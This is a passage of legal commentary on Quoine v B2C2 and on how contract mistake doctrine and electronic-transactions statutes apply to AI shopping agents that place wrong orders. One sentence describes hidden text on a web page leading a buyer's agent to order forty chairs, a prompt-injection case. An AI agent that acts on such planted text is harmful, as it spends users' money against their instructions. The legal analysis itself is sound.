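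The rule can be harsh. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), the companies settled a claim over a ship that had taken too long to unload. Statoil's employee calculated the amount using 13 October 2006 as the date unloading finished, when the correct date was 24 October. Louis Dreyfus's employee noticed the mistake and kept quiet. The settlement still bound Statoil, because the date was a reason for agreeing to the figure and not a term of the settlement.

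Pulsar's co-founder said that his firm had never contemplated trading at prices so far from the market. The trial judge believed him and treated this as a mistake about price, which is a term of the contract. Menon accepted that the belief was genuine but did not classify it as a mistake about a term. Both programs had worked as intended, and the price was the result. The borrowers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not fail, or that it would stop trading if it did. He compared them to someone who accepts a stranger's offer because a third person has told them a falsehood. They may have a complaint against the person who told it, but it does not undo the deal with the stranger.

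This differs from the S$66 printer case, where the price on the website was an error that nobody at Digilandmall had chosen. Boonen had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin, and the borrowers' orders specified no price.

Suppose an office has a simple program that reorders chairs when its stock records show a shortage. A fault wipes the records, and the program orders forty chairs for a fully furnished office. On the majority's reasoning, the office has made a wrong assumption about its stock, so the common law would hold it to the purchase even if the dealer guessed what had happened. If instead the program was supposed to order one chair and a transmission fault changed the 1 to 40, the quantity itself is wrong, and what the dealer knew matters.

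The two offices suffered similar misfortunes, and it is not obvious why their rights should differ so much. The classification also depends on how one describes the mistake, since two courts classified the same belief of Pulsar's differently. The more a program sets its terms from incoming data, the more often bad data will count as a wrong assumption, and the less often the common law will help.

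The majority left open whether equity might be more generous and treat a wrong assumption as enough. So they assumed for the sake of argument that the borrowers' mistake was of the right kind, and went on to consider what B2C2 had known.

### Whose knowledge, and when

Quoine asked the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face on the floor of an exchange just before the trades, and argued that nobody there would have agreed to pay 10 bitcoin for an ether and that B2C2 would have known it. Both courts rejected this hypothetical as artificial. The traders had chosen to deal through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review the results, so a court should not give them one afterwards.

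The trial judge compared the programs to a kitchen blender and a robot on a car assembly line, machines with no minds of their own, so he looked for a person whose knowledge could count. For a blender, that person is the cook who switches it on, but for trading software it is the programmer who determined how it would behave. The judge therefore looked at what the programmer knew when writing the relevant part of the software.

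The majority adopted this rule but extended the period. A court should consider what the programmer, or the person running the program, knew at any time from when the code was written until the contract was formed. Otherwise a trader could write a program in good faith, discover a week later that customers were trading with it by mistake, and leave it running to collect the money.

Boonen had settled on the price of 10 bitcoin in June 2016, but the borrowers' mistake did not arise until April 2017. Commenting on the trial judgment, Nik Yeo and Joseph Farmer had already asked how a programmer could have known of a mistake that had not yet happened. They suggested that it might be enough if the programmer had foreseen that sort of mistake and the code had not changed since.

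Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik were more critical, arguing that a person who does not know a contract is being made cannot know that the other side is mistaken about it. Taken literally, the ordinary rule would protect everyone who trades by algorithm from the doctrine of unilateral mistake, however blatant the error, which they thought could not be right. But they found it equally unrealistic to treat a programmer as knowing the future.

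Menon replied that programmers need not foresee the particular mistake, because the law is concerned with the type of mistake and not its details. The question is whether the programmer wrote the program with actual or constructive knowledge that the offer "would only ever be accepted" by someone acting under a mistake, and was acting to take advantage of it. If so, it does not matter that the mistake came later. The longer period also covers a programmer who learned of the mistake only after writing the code.

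This answers the objection for deliberate traps. Someone who programs a computer to offer ether at 10 bitcoin, believing that only a malfunctioning system would buy at that price, cannot rely on the fact that the malfunction had not yet happened.

The majority's rule does much less about traders who have given the matter little thought. The words "only ever" are hard to satisfy, since a programmer who expects most buyers at a price to be mistaken, but can imagine a few who are not, seems to fall outside them. The question also requires an intention to exploit the mistake, which the common-law test in Digilandmall did not. The longer period matters only if somebody is monitoring the trades. B2C2's two founders did so between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. GMT, but these trades took place shortly before midnight. A firm that never looks at its program's trades will seldom learn anything that a court could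 hold against it.

### What Boonen knew

Quoine had some evidence that the fallback price was a trap. Boonen had lowered it twice, from a number close to infinity to about 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and he admitted that he wanted a price that exchanges would not reject. Quoine's expert, Vikram Kapoor, also found that the fallback worked for sales but not for purchases. B2C2's software blocked orders worth less than about $20, so when Kapoor simulated a purchase at the low fallback price, the $2.43 order never reached the exchange. Sales had an upper limit, but it applied to the ether B2C2 would sell, not the bitcoin it would receive.

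B2C2 had changed its software's settings on 13 April, the day the Quoter Program failed. Kapoor thought B2C2 might have done this to profit from the thinning market.

Boonen answered each point. He had replaced the earlier fallback, a single figure for every currency pair, with separate figures when B2C2 began trading the volatile South African rand. He limited sales of ether because he considered it the riskier currency. The change on 13 April was a routine adjustment to B2C2's holdings, and he had not noticed the market thinning because the market was small and he rarely checked it. He said he had picked a price B2C2 "would not regret" if anyone accepted it.

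The trial judge believed Boonen. He found that Boonen knew the order book might empty and hoped to profit if an order at the fallback price ever went through, but thought this unlikely and did not consider in detail how it might happen. He also found that Boonen knew somebody's error was one possible cause, but did not think it was the only one. The judge called the programming opportunistic but not sinister, but still described the question of mistake as the most troubling in the case.

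The majority saw no reason to disturb these findings, since they had not heard the witnesses. Menon wrote that to foresee the borrowers' mistake, Boonen would have had to predict "a perfect storm of events". On the morning after the trades, Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown", and Quoine presented the email as proof that he recognised a mistake. Menon replied that it showed only what Boonen thought after the contracts were made. If anything, the email helped B2C2, because someone who had planned to exploit such a mistake would probably not have reported the problem once the plan worked.

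The trial judge's test for constructive knowledge weakened what could have been a more promising argument for Quoine. The judge imagined a reasonable person in Boonen's exact position, with the same reasons and motives, and asked whether that person could have thought as Boonen did. An honest programmer with a sensible explanation will almost always pass this test, so it adds little to the question of actual knowledge, which the judge had already decided in Boonen's favour.

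Quoine's two other arguments failed. A mistake shared by both sides can also undo a contract, but B2C2 was not mistaken, because it had intended its price. The law of unjust enrichment sometimes requires people to return money they should not have received, but B2C2 was entitled to the bitcoin under valid contracts.

### Who lost, and how much

Quoine was liable to B2C2 for breach of contract because it reversed trades that its terms made irreversible. The courts did not hold it liable for the forgotten passwords, and they did not order Pulsar or Tomita to pay anything, since neither was a party to the case. Because the trades were valid, Quoine could not use invalidity as an excuse for cancelling them.

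In principle the loss fell on the borrowers, who had bought ether at 250 times its value and would have to make up the missing bitcoin. But Quoine was liable to B2C2 and had to try to recover the bitcoin from customers whose accounts had never held that much. Those customers might also have had claims against Quoine. The trial judge mentioned that the missing balance check might have given Pulsar a claim under its loan agreement, but made no finding.

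Quoine defeated one of B2C2's arguments, that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust, which would have made it B2C2's property in Quoine's care. The trial judge had accepted this argument, mainly because Quoine kept customers' assets separate from its own. Menon held that separation is not enough without a clear intention to create a trust. Quoine's database recorded what it owed each customer, but the bitcoin it had in storage did not need to match those records, and Quoine bought more when it ran short. He thought this was closer to a bank deposit. He also relied on the Risk Disclosure Statement, which did not supply contract terms but warned customers that they might lose their assets if Quoine went bankrupt. The majority left open whether bitcoin is property that anyone can hold on trust.

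B2C2 wanted the bitcoin itself, but the trial judge refused to order Quoine to hand it over and left B2C2 to claim damages. Bitcoin's price had risen substantially since the trades in April 2017, so Quoine would have had to buy the coins at a much higher price. B2C2 was also a market maker, not an investor, and its software had started selling the coins as soon as they arrived.

Two months after the trial judgment, the same judge, Simon Thorley, gave a separate ruling on remedies in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019). He held that B2C2 could not be compensated twice for one wrong by claiming under both contract and trust. He allowed the assessment of damages to begin before the appeal and invited B2C2 to apply for an interim payment. The trust claim then failed on appeal, which left B2C2 with damages for breach of contract. Neither the remedies ruling nor the appeal judgment set the amount.

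The dispute was over 3,084.79 bitcoin, the amount B2C2 had received minus exactly 0.25%, which was probably the trading fee. Quoine's terms of use limited its liability to a customer, whatever the cause, to the amount the customer had paid for its services. Thorley left the effect of that clause to the assessment of damages. If the clause applied, B2C2 could recover no more than the fees it had paid Quoine, even if it won on every question about the trades.

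## The dissent in Quoine, and agents that are not deterministic

Jonathan Mance, a retired UK Supreme Court judge who sat on the Singapore appeal, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed with the majority on most points, including that the cancellation clause was not part of the contract and that the borrowers had made no mistake about a term. The borrowers therefore had no remedy at common law, but Mance thought equity was flexible enough to undo a contract for a fundamental mistake about the circumstances, a question the majority had left open. In human terms, he wrote, the borrowers' mistake was as fundamental as the one about the S$66 printers.

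### What a reasonable trader would have thought

The majority asked what Maxime Boonen knew, though he had set B2C2's fallback price ten months before the trades. Mance objected that this approach leaves out the evidence on which mistake cases usually depend. A buyer who knows the market will spot the error when goods normally sold by the piece are offered at a price per pound. Boonen had to set his price without knowing what the market would be at the time of the trades. Quoine would have had to show either that he foresaw those trades, which is impossible, or that he knew any trade at his price, at any time, could only be a mistake.

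Mance would have asked whether any reasonable trader on the exchange, knowing what had happened, could have attributed the trades to anything except a gross error. This resembles the argument about a meeting on the trading floor, which the majority rejected as artificial. Mance answered that his test required a court to decide only whether two people would have recognised a breakdown, not to guess what they might have agreed.

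Mance's best evidence that B2C2 would have recognised a mistake was an email about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" that Boonen sent at 6.15 the next morning. Menon had discounted the email because the contracts already existed by then, but Mance considered it the key to Boonen's state of mind and found it curious that the trial judge had not mentioned it. Boonen testified that he had checked both systems, found no fault, and supposed that something incredible had happened in the market overnight. Mance replied that Boonen cannot have thought this for more than a second, because B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges and could see that nothing like that had happened.

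Mance accepted that using computers carries risks, but he did not think these included being bound by a contract that anyone who learned of it would recognise as the result of a malfunction. He wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them have not submitted unconditionally to whatever they do.

### Third parties and the mistaken side's fault

Mance preferred equity partly because programs act quickly. B2C2's software might have sold the bitcoin at a normal price to an innocent buyer before anyone noticed the problem. If the first contract were void, that buyer could suffer, whereas equity can protect third parties. The software had in fact sold some of the bitcoin, but nobody argued that those sales should prevent the reversal.

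Fu's student note on the case, in *Algorithmic Contracts*, questions this reasoning. Following the academics Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, Fu suggests that if the problem is the danger to third parties, then perhaps a mistake should never make a contract void, whether people or programs made the contract. Fu also points out that undoing a contract returns what each side handed over but does not compensate a party for money it spent relying on the deal. German law does compensate that party, unless it knew or should have known of the mistake. Under such a rule, a buyer whose agent ordered forty chairs instead of one could return them but would have to pay for an innocent dealer's wasted freight. Neither the majority nor Mance offered that compromise.

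Quoine's carelessness was a harder problem for Mance. The Singapore International Commercial Court had listed seven errors and omissions without which Quoine would probably have avoided liability. These included the forgotten passwords and the missing clause. Quoine had also not built a circuit breaker to stop trading when the order book was empty, a block on orders at abnormal prices, or a price range for forced purchases.

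Mance weighed this fault, as the Digilandmall decision required, but did not treat it as decisive. He did not think these errors bad enough to justify a loss of perhaps millions of dollars for one side and an equal windfall for the other. He added that the same trades could have happened without any fault, for example if a mouse had eaten the cable that brought in outside prices or a digger had cut it.

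That is a good reason to protect the borrowers, who had no control over Quoine's systems, but a weaker reason to protect Quoine, which could have prevented the trades cheaply and would have escaped the loss caused by its own poor design. Mance answered that Quoine was acting for the borrowers when it reversed the trades, and that a lender closing a customer's position has to consider the customer's interests.

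### Certainty and the chance to bargain

The majority argued mainly that traders need to know whether their trades will hold. A market maker that buys on one exchange may sell on another moments later, and if someone then cancels the purchase the next day, it is left with only the sale. Since these traders had not bargained for a right of review, Menon would not let a court give them "another last look".

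Mance replied that judges have developed many rules, including those on misrepresentation and duress, that protect parties who could have written their own terms but didn't. The question is whether the parties should be taken to have accepted the risk. Fu adds that customers of a trading platform usually deal on the operator's standard terms, so the borrowers had little chance to bargain for anything, while Quoine wrote the terms itself.

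Mance's test gives a clear answer for a price 250 times the market rate, but not for every strange price. *Making Mistakes with Machines* (Dhanoa, 2021) describes the "flash crash" of 2010, when a US share index fell 9% within minutes. A mutual fund's program had sold heavily, and other traders' programs then sold faster and faster. The programs were following their code, so a reasonable trader who knew all the facts might have called the prices absurd without being able to say that anything had broken.

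The majority's rule is not very predictable either. Two courts disagreed about whether the borrowers had made a mistake about price, and the rest of the argument depended on cross-examining Boonen about why he had chosen a particular number. Under Mance's test, the main evidence would be market prices, which both sides could easily have checked.

Mance's position is most vulnerable on conscience. Under the Digilandmall decision, whether a person acts unconscionably depends on what that person knows, and B2C2 knew nothing until the trades were complete. Mance answered that it can be unconscionable to insist on keeping a windfall after learning how it arose. He cited an English case in which he had given the judgment himself. The seller of a car had left a valuable registration plate on it by mistake, and the court held that the buyer had to pay for the plate if he kept it. But that buyer had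 never bargained for the plate, whereas B2C2 had contracts for every bitcoin it received. Older English authority, which the trial judge had quoted, also goes against Mance. It holds that someone whose conscience was clear when the deal was made may keep a lucky bargain, even if "some high-minded men" would give it up.

Neither approach treats people and programs alike. The majority let B2C2 benefit from trades that it could not have kept if Boonen had been watching the screen, because he would have seen the error. Mance's test, read broadly, could deprive a firm of a contract that a careless human would keep, since in Singapore an honest failure to notice a mistake is not unconscionable. Mance did not rule on that situation, because he was sure that B2C2 would have recognised the error, not merely that it should have. If his test is limited to errors that a human would have recognised, it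 comes closer to treating automated and human trades equally, and it seems the better answer to the facts of Quoine.

### When nobody chose the output

The majority could apply its rule because Boonen had chosen B2C2's price, so a court could ask him why. When an AI agent orders forty chairs, there may be no one who chose that number. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, anticipated such cases. He wrote that the law on knowledge would develop as disputes arose, particularly where a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own", but he declined to go further than his case required.

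Whether an AI agent falls outside the majority's rule depends on what "deterministic" means. Tan (2022), in *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, draws the distinction for neural networks, which current AI agents run on. A network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. Tan calls a network non-deterministic if its weights keep changing after release, because the same input can then produce different outputs on different days. Tan does not count a network as non-deterministic if the developer fixes its weights, because the same input should in theory always produce the same output.

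Many shopping agents may be deterministic by that definition, because providers commonly fix a model's weights before releasing it. Most language models choose their words partly at random, but a provider can turn the randomness off. That would make an order for forty chairs repeatable without making it anybody's decision. The majority traced the output to a programmer's choice, and that reasoning fails when no such choice exists, even if the software would do the same thing every time.

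In remarks published by the Singapore Judiciary, a judge said that the logic of Quoine may not apply to non-deterministic systems, because the court confined its reasoning to deterministic ones. According to a guide from the legal publisher Chambers and Partners, the case also leaves open what happens when a program has several programmers. Because Boonen was both programmer and director, the court did not have to choose between the person who wrote the code and the people who ran the business.

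### Whose knowledge counts

Suppose the dealer in the chair example also sells through an AI agent, which accepts the order for forty chairs at two in the morning. To escape the contract, the buyer has to show that the dealer's side knew of the mistake.

The buyer must first show a mistake about a term. Thorley held that the person for whom the computer placed the order must have been mistaken about the terms on which it was programmed to make a contract. The buyer believed that the agent would order one chair, and quantity is a term. The dealer could reply that the buyer, like Quoine's borrowers, merely misjudged how a system would behave. But the buyer has a better argument than the borrowers did, because everyone in Quoine agreed that both programs had worked as intended, which is hard to say of an agent that buys forty chairs for someone who asked for one.

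The next question is whose knowledge counts as the dealer's. The closest equivalent to Boonen is the provider that trained the dealer's sales agent, but if the provider's knowledge counted, the buyer would nearly always lose. The provider knows that AI agents sometimes order the wrong quantity, but it has never heard of this buyer and did not design its model to profit from this kind of error. Dhanoa and Fu both make this objection about off-the-shelf trading programs. Dhanoa argues that a court wanting to know what a client meant by a contract would not ask only the lawyer who drafted it.

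Dhanoa thinks the Singapore courts reached the right result but should also have considered the firm that used the program, including what it told the programmer to do and why it chose that program over another. In the chair example, that firm is the dealer, which deployed the sales agent. If its managers knew that customers' agents often sent inflated orders, and switched off the confirmation step because those orders were profitable, the buyer would have a strong case. The majority's rule already allows for some of this, since it covers what the person running a program learns before the contract is made. Thorley also quoted a UK Supreme Court judge, Lord Briggs, who expected that courts used to finding the governing mind of a company could do the same for robots. That still leaves a gap where nobody knew about the order before the contract was made, as with a shop owner who was asleep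 when it came in or a trading firm that never checks its programs.

According to Fu, Low and Mik distinguish the technical work of writing a program from the commercial decisions about how it should trade. For an AI agent, those decisions often appear in written instructions, perhaps from a sales manager. If the manager told the agent to accept unusually large orders at once, before the customer can cancel, the buyer of the forty chairs could rely on that as good evidence of a plan to profit from mistakes. An instruction to be polite and fill orders promptly would not show such a plan. This approach works worst for the most capable agents, because the more the manager leaves to the agent, the less the manager knows about any particular sale.

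The agent's record may be more informative. Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, and the deployer can keep the text. Suppose the sales agent wrote that this customer had bought one chair in three years and that forty was probably an error, and then accepted the order. If a human clerk had thought this, the law would treat the clerk's knowledge as the dealer's, just as it treated Mark Yeow's knowledge as his brother's in the printer case. If the law treated the agent's written reasoning the same way, the buyer could undo the sale. This would also remove the timing problem that troubled Low and Mik, because the agent produced the text during the sale, not months earlier.

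One objection is that software is not a legal agent, so the rule about clerks does not directly apply to it. The text also may not reveal what the system "knew", because a written explanation may not match the calculation that produced the decision. Tan describes neural networks as black boxes whose internal logic people cannot follow. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes a commentator, Oliver, who expects that working out what an AI program believed would be difficult, unpredictable and expensive for courts. Dealers would also have a reason to delete the text, or to tell their agents not to comment on customers' orders. A court could treat that as wilful blindness only if the dealer had a real reason to suspect mistakes.

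The record is probably more useful as evidence of what information the dealer's system had. A court could then decide what a reasonable dealer with that information would have noticed, without deciding whether software can know anything.

None of these approaches helps the buyer who overpaid by $55 for one chair. Even if the dealer, its sales manager and its agent all knew about the cheaper one, there was no mistake about the terms for them to know about.

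### Obvious mistakes and accepted risks

Mance's test does not require a court to look for a mind, so it is easier to apply to AI agents than the majority's rule. Cheong and Zou (2025) report a similar proposal in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*. The academic Vincent Ooi would leave the risk of software failure with whoever deployed the software, unless the mistake was so obvious that it would be unreasonable for the other side to exploit it. Under the UNCITRAL model law, what the other party knew or should have known also matters.

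Quoine was an easy case for a test of this kind, because anyone could compare 10 bitcoin with the market price. The forty chairs were fairly priced, and the only sign of a mistake was the difference between the order and the buyer's private instruction. If the imaginary reasonable dealer knows the instruction, every departure from it is obvious, and no sale to an AI agent is safe. The test is workable only if the dealer's knowledge is limited to what a real seller could have seen, such as the customer's past orders and delivery address. The buyer would then have a good chance if the address was a private house, and a poor one if it was an office block.

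American law could block the claim earlier. It lets a mistaken party undo a contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, but not if the mistaken party bore the risk of it. A party can bear the risk by agreement, or by going ahead while aware of how little it knows about the relevant facts. Dhanoa proposes asking about risk first when programs make contracts. That could be harsh on people who use AI agents, since a dealer could argue that everyone knows these agents are unpredictable and that the buyer used one anyway. The argument would be stronger against a firm that had tested the agent and seen it fail than against a consumer who had only read its advertising.

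Law reform bodies have so far said more about ordinary code than about AI. In November 2021 the Law Commission's *Smart contracts* concluded that the law of England and Wales could already accommodate contracts that computer programs carry out automatically. Legal Futures' *No need for new laws on smart contracts, Law Commission says* reports that the Commission proposed interpreting a term written in code by what it would mean to a "reasonable coder", a reasonable person who understands code. A coder could have read Boonen's fallback price in B2C2's software, but nobody can find a line in a neural network's weights that sets how many chairs to buy. The test would not have resolved Quoine anyway, because the parties agreed about what the code did and disputed what people had known.

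The law firm Burges Salmon, commenting on the Commission's advice on smart contracts, thought legislation might be needed as the technology developed. The majority in Quoine had said much the same about algorithmic trading. The Commission was less confident in its 2025 paper on AI than in that advice, and warned that there may be no person liable for what an AI system does.

Cheong and Zou would rely less on the law of mistake and more on statutes against unconscionable conduct. Under a provision of the US Uniform Commercial Code, courts can let greater unfairness in the process make up for less unfairness in the terms, or the reverse. Under the Australian Consumer Law, a court can examine a company's whole "system of conduct".

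The Australian approach might even apply to the overpriced chair. Suppose a seller designed its web pages so that AI agents regularly chose the $295 chair over the $240 one. No single sale would involve a mistake about its terms, and few customers would sue over $55, but thousands of such sales could reveal a system. The competition regulator, which can collect evidence from many sales, brought the leading Australian case that Cheong and Zou discuss.

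## Electronic-transactions statutes: who is bound and which errors can be undone

The judges in Quoine had to rely on older cases about ticket machines and insurance software to decide whether two programs could make a contract. Most American states had answered that question years earlier by enacting the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. According to the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted it, with minor variations.

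UETA removes legal obstacles to electronic dealing, such as rules that require a signature on paper, and leaves most of contract law unchanged. It makes people responsible for what their programs order. It also lets individuals cancel certain mistaken orders, but its text gives little support to some commentators' view that this right extends to mistakes by a buyer's own AI agent.

### The user of the program is bound

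UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to transactions without an individual's review. This covers both a website's checkout and an AI shopping agent. According to the drafters' official comments, an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not an agent under the law on authority.

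Under section 9, an electronic record such as an order is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. According to the comments, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, such as a computer that issues a purchase order when stock reaches a programmed level. Under section 14, two electronic agents can make a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or saw the terms. A person cannot get out of the contract by saying they never intended it, because the intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine".

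Proskauer points out that this phrase treats programming and use as if they expressed the same intention. A developer could program a shopping tool to prefer a partner's store even when the goods there are poor value for the user. The introduction to UETA states more clearly that the machine's actions bind its user. That would bind the buyer to the dealer in both versions of the chair example, whatever the developer intended.

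The examples in the drafters' comments give the buyer one argument. They attribute an order to an employer when an employee places it with authority, and to a computer's owner when the computer places it within set parameters. An order for forty chairs is outside the parameters set by a buyer who asked for one. But the comments never say that such an order is attributable to nobody, and the theory that software is a tool suggests that it is still attributable to the user.

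Manipulation by an outsider is harder to classify. According to the comments, someone will occasionally blame a hacker for an order, and the other side will answer with evidence from a security procedure, such as a password. Such evidence works for disputes over stolen access. But if hidden text on a web page leads the buyer's own agent to order forty chairs, the agent uses the buyer's real account and password, so the order looks like the buyer's act.

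The drafters also foresaw that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to interpret the definition with that in mind. A buyer could argue that an AI agent has something like a will of its own, so the reason for holding its user responsible no longer applies. DeMott, who treats ordinary programs as their users' instruments, rejects this kind of argument in a 2026 article. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reports that DeMott treats AI agents as instruments too, and that their ability to operate independently makes no legal difference in her view.

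The federal E-SIGN Act covers interstate commerce but generally gives way to UETA in states that have enacted it. Under E-SIGN, no one can challenge a contract solely because electronic agents were involved, provided that the agents' action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law determines when an action is attributable. This requirement matters most in New York, whose electronic-signature statute does not mention electronic agents. The law firm Proskauer thinks a New York court might apply E-SIGN or look to UETA for guidance.

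### The conditions for cancelling an order

Section 10 of UETA covers changes and errors that occur when one party to a transaction sends a record to the other. The comments illustrate the difference with a buyer who wants 100 widgets. It is a change if the buyer orders 100 and the buyer's own computer system turns the order into 1,000, and an error if the buyer types 1,000 by mistake.

Paragraph (1) applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure for catching such problems. If only one party follows the procedure, and the other would have caught the problem by following it too, the party who complied can cancel. Suppose a dealer agrees to telephone the buyer about any order for more than five chairs, then ships forty without calling. The buyer could cancel whether the mistake was a person's or a machine's.

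Paragraph (1) therefore suits AI agents well, but only if buyer and seller have agreed on a procedure beforehand. The Future of Privacy Forum describes technical protocols for communicating the limits of an agent's authority to a seller. If both sides had agreed to use one, and the dealer's system ignored a limit of one chair, the buyer would have a strong argument under paragraph (1).

Paragraph (2) protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, even without a prior agreement. For example, a woman who places her own order on a dealer's website and types 40 instead of 1 can cancel the order if she meets four conditions.

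Paragraph (2) applies only if the website gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. A confirmation screen showing the quantity would count as an opportunity, as would a message she had to accept before the order went through. She cannot rely on paragraph (2) if she clicked past the screen without reading it.

Once she learns of the error, she must promptly tell the dealer about it and say that she did not intend to be bound. How quickly she must act depends on the circumstances, including how easily she can reach the dealer.

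She must also take reasonable steps to return the chairs, following any reasonable instructions from the dealer. A seller may instead tell the buyer to destroy some items, such as a downloaded file.

Finally, she must not have used the chairs or received any benefit or value from them. She would probably have to send back all forty and order one again, because a buyer who keeps a chair has benefited from the order she wants to cancel. This condition excludes many purchases. Someone who buys information by mistake, for example, benefits from it by reading it. The comments also exclude goods whose value changes between delivery and the first chance to return them, so a buyer could seldom undo a mistaken purchase of cryptocurrency.

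The dealer cannot remove this right through its terms of sale. The drafters saw no reason to allow a waiver when a seller could avoid the problem by adding a confirmation step. Maine's enacted version, *MRS Title 10, §9410. Effect of Change or Error*, contains the same prohibition.

Paragraph (3) leaves all other changes and errors to the parties' contract and to other law, including the law of mistake.

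### Mistakes by the buyer's own agent

The Future of Privacy Forum reads section 10 as letting individuals cancel purchases by an AI agent if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. Stern and Greenwood, writing for Stanford's CodeX centre, take the same view. They imagine a shopping assistant that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, and ask whether any such purchase is final before the user can review it. They advise companies to add a review step, partly because a user who sees an error and does nothing has arguably accepted the purchase.

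The wording of paragraph (2) does not fit this case. It covers only mistakes that an individual makes while dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". When a buyer clearly asks for one chair and the buyer's own agent orders forty, the individual has made no error, and the agent is not another person's. The drafters' comments limit paragraph (2) to human error. They class a mistake by an electronic agent as a "system error", which falls under the agreed security procedure, if there is one, and otherwise under the law of mistake. The widget illustration also supports this narrower reading. In it, the buyer's own system inflates an order, and the drafters class the result as a change, which paragraph (2) does not mention.

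A defender of the broader reading could reply that a shopping agent belongs to the company that offers it, so the customer would be dealing with another person's electronic agent, and a badly worded request could be the customer's error. But section 10 covers records that pass between the parties to a transaction, and the company behind the agent is usually not a party to the sale. The reply also makes it harder to explain why the customer is bound at all, since it is odd to treat the agent as the company's under section 10 but the customer's under section 9.

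The reply is stronger when the seller supplies the assistant. If a customer mistakenly asks a retailer's assistant for forty chairs, and the assistant places the order without showing the quantity, the customer has made an error in dealing with the other party's electronic agent. If she had asked for one chair and received forty, she would not need section 10, because she could argue that she never offered to buy forty.

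The broader reading also gives the wrong party the incentive to prevent errors. The drafters wanted companies that use electronic agents to build in safeguards for the people who deal with those agents. When a buyer uses an independent shopping agent, the agent's provider or deployer decides whether the buyer sees a confirmation screen, but the seller has to take back the goods. The seller could protect itself only by refusing orders from agents or by demanding proof that a person had approved each order.

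Proskauer is more cautious than the other commentators. It thinks section 10 "may be relevant" when an agent misunderstands a request, such as when a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and gets 101 two-packs. If none of the error rules applies, it expects the contract and the law of mistake to govern. Stern and Greenwood called the practical effect of these provisions "largely untested", and none of these commentators cites a court decision applying section 10 to a buyer's own agent. A court could read paragraph (2) to protect a consumer, since the comments are guidance and not part of the statute, but it would have to stretch the wording a long way.

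### The chair orders under both readings

Suppose the woman who works from home uses a shopping agent, and it orders forty chairs for $11,200 without asking her. On the broader reading, she can notify the dealer that day, send the chairs back unused and recover her money. The dealer bears the cost of delivery, even if the order looked normal.

On the narrower reading, she must rely on the law of mistake. The result depends on whether the dealer had reason to know that something was wrong, and on whether she bore the risk of her agent's errors. If she fails, she loses about $3,900 after reselling the chairs she does not want.

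The choice of reading also determines how much the contract matters. No term can remove a right under paragraph (2), so Stern and Greenwood think disclaimers cannot stop users from reversing their agents' mistakes. Under paragraph (3), a term that clearly put the risk of agents' errors on the buyer could defeat her claim, unless a court found the term too unfair to enforce.

A company that received forty chairs would probably fail on either reading, because paragraph (2) gives the right to an "individual", a word UETA uses separately from "corporation". The outcome is less clear when an employee mistypes an order for an employer, because paragraph (2), unlike section 14, does not expressly mention individuals who act for someone else.

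Even the broader reading helps the buyer of the $295 chair only if a poor choice counts as an error. UETA does not define "error," but the order correctly recorded the chair and price that the agent had selected. If overlooking a better offer were an error, buyers could return almost any unused item that an agent had bought without confirmation. Section 10 was not meant to create such a general right to change one's mind.

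A confirmation screen would end the right anyway, and it would do little for this buyer because it would show one chair at $295, which is within her limit, and probably not the equally good chair at $240. The screen is a better safeguard against an order for forty chairs, although Proskauer expects people who grow used to their agents to approve purchases without checking them carefully.

### Input errors outside the United States

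Article 14 of the 2005 United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts contains a similar rule for business contracts between parties in different countries, but it does not cover purchases for personal or household use. A natural person who makes an input error while dealing with another party's automated system can withdraw the part of the message that contains the error if the system gave no opportunity to correct it. The person must notify the other party as soon as possible and must not have received any material benefit from the goods or services.

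The article helps some buyers whom UETA may leave out. A firm can rely on it when an employee mistypes an order, because the right extends to the party for whom the person was acting. But it helps no more than UETA does when an AI agent makes the mistake. If an agent turns a clear request for one chair into an order for forty, no natural person has made an input error, and the Convention leaves other kinds of error to other law.

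South Africa's *Electronic Communications and Transactions Act* (2002), as published by Acts Online, even more explicitly limits its error rule to a natural person who "interacts directly" with another person's electronic agent, which rules out someone whose own software does the interacting. The conditions resemble those in UETA, but when they are met no agreement forms, whereas under UETA the individual has to cancel the agreement.

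The same section presumes that people who use electronic agents are bound by the resulting agreements, whether or not they reviewed them. But a party that deals with an electronic agent is not bound unless a natural person representing that party could have reviewed the terms beforehand. If the buyer's agent purchases from an ordinary web page, the buyer could have read the terms there. If it instead negotiates with the dealer's agent and they settle new terms within a second, the buyer can argue that nobody had a real chance to review them. This argument does not depend on an error, so it could release the buyer from a $295 purchase as easily as from an order for forty chairs. It could also release the dealer, who was dealing with an electronic agent too.

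### An exception for malfunctions

Some African statutes also make an exception to attribution. One, reproduced on the website ICT Policy Africa, treats an automated message as sent by the person on whose behalf the system was programmed (the originator) "unless the originator proves that the information system did not properly execute such programming". Section 25 of the South African Act has a similar exception.

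Suppose a fault in the buyer's ordering system turns an order for one chair into an order for forty. In the United States, the order still counts as the buyer's, and whether it can be undone usually depends on what the dealer knew or had reason to know. Under the African rule, if the buyer proves the fault, the law treats the buyer as never having sent the order. The dealer then has no contract to enforce and must bear the cost of delivering and collecting the chairs, even if it could not have detected the fault. The exception therefore moves the loss from the party that chose and maintained the system to a party that had no control over it.

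For ordinary software the damage to sellers is limited, because programs often produce bad results by following their code correctly. If a developer writes software to resubmit an order whenever a page fails to load, and it sends forty orders, the software has properly executed bad programming. Both trading programs in Quoine also ran as coded. The buyer also has to prove the malfunction, which is reasonable when the buyer runs the system and keeps its records.
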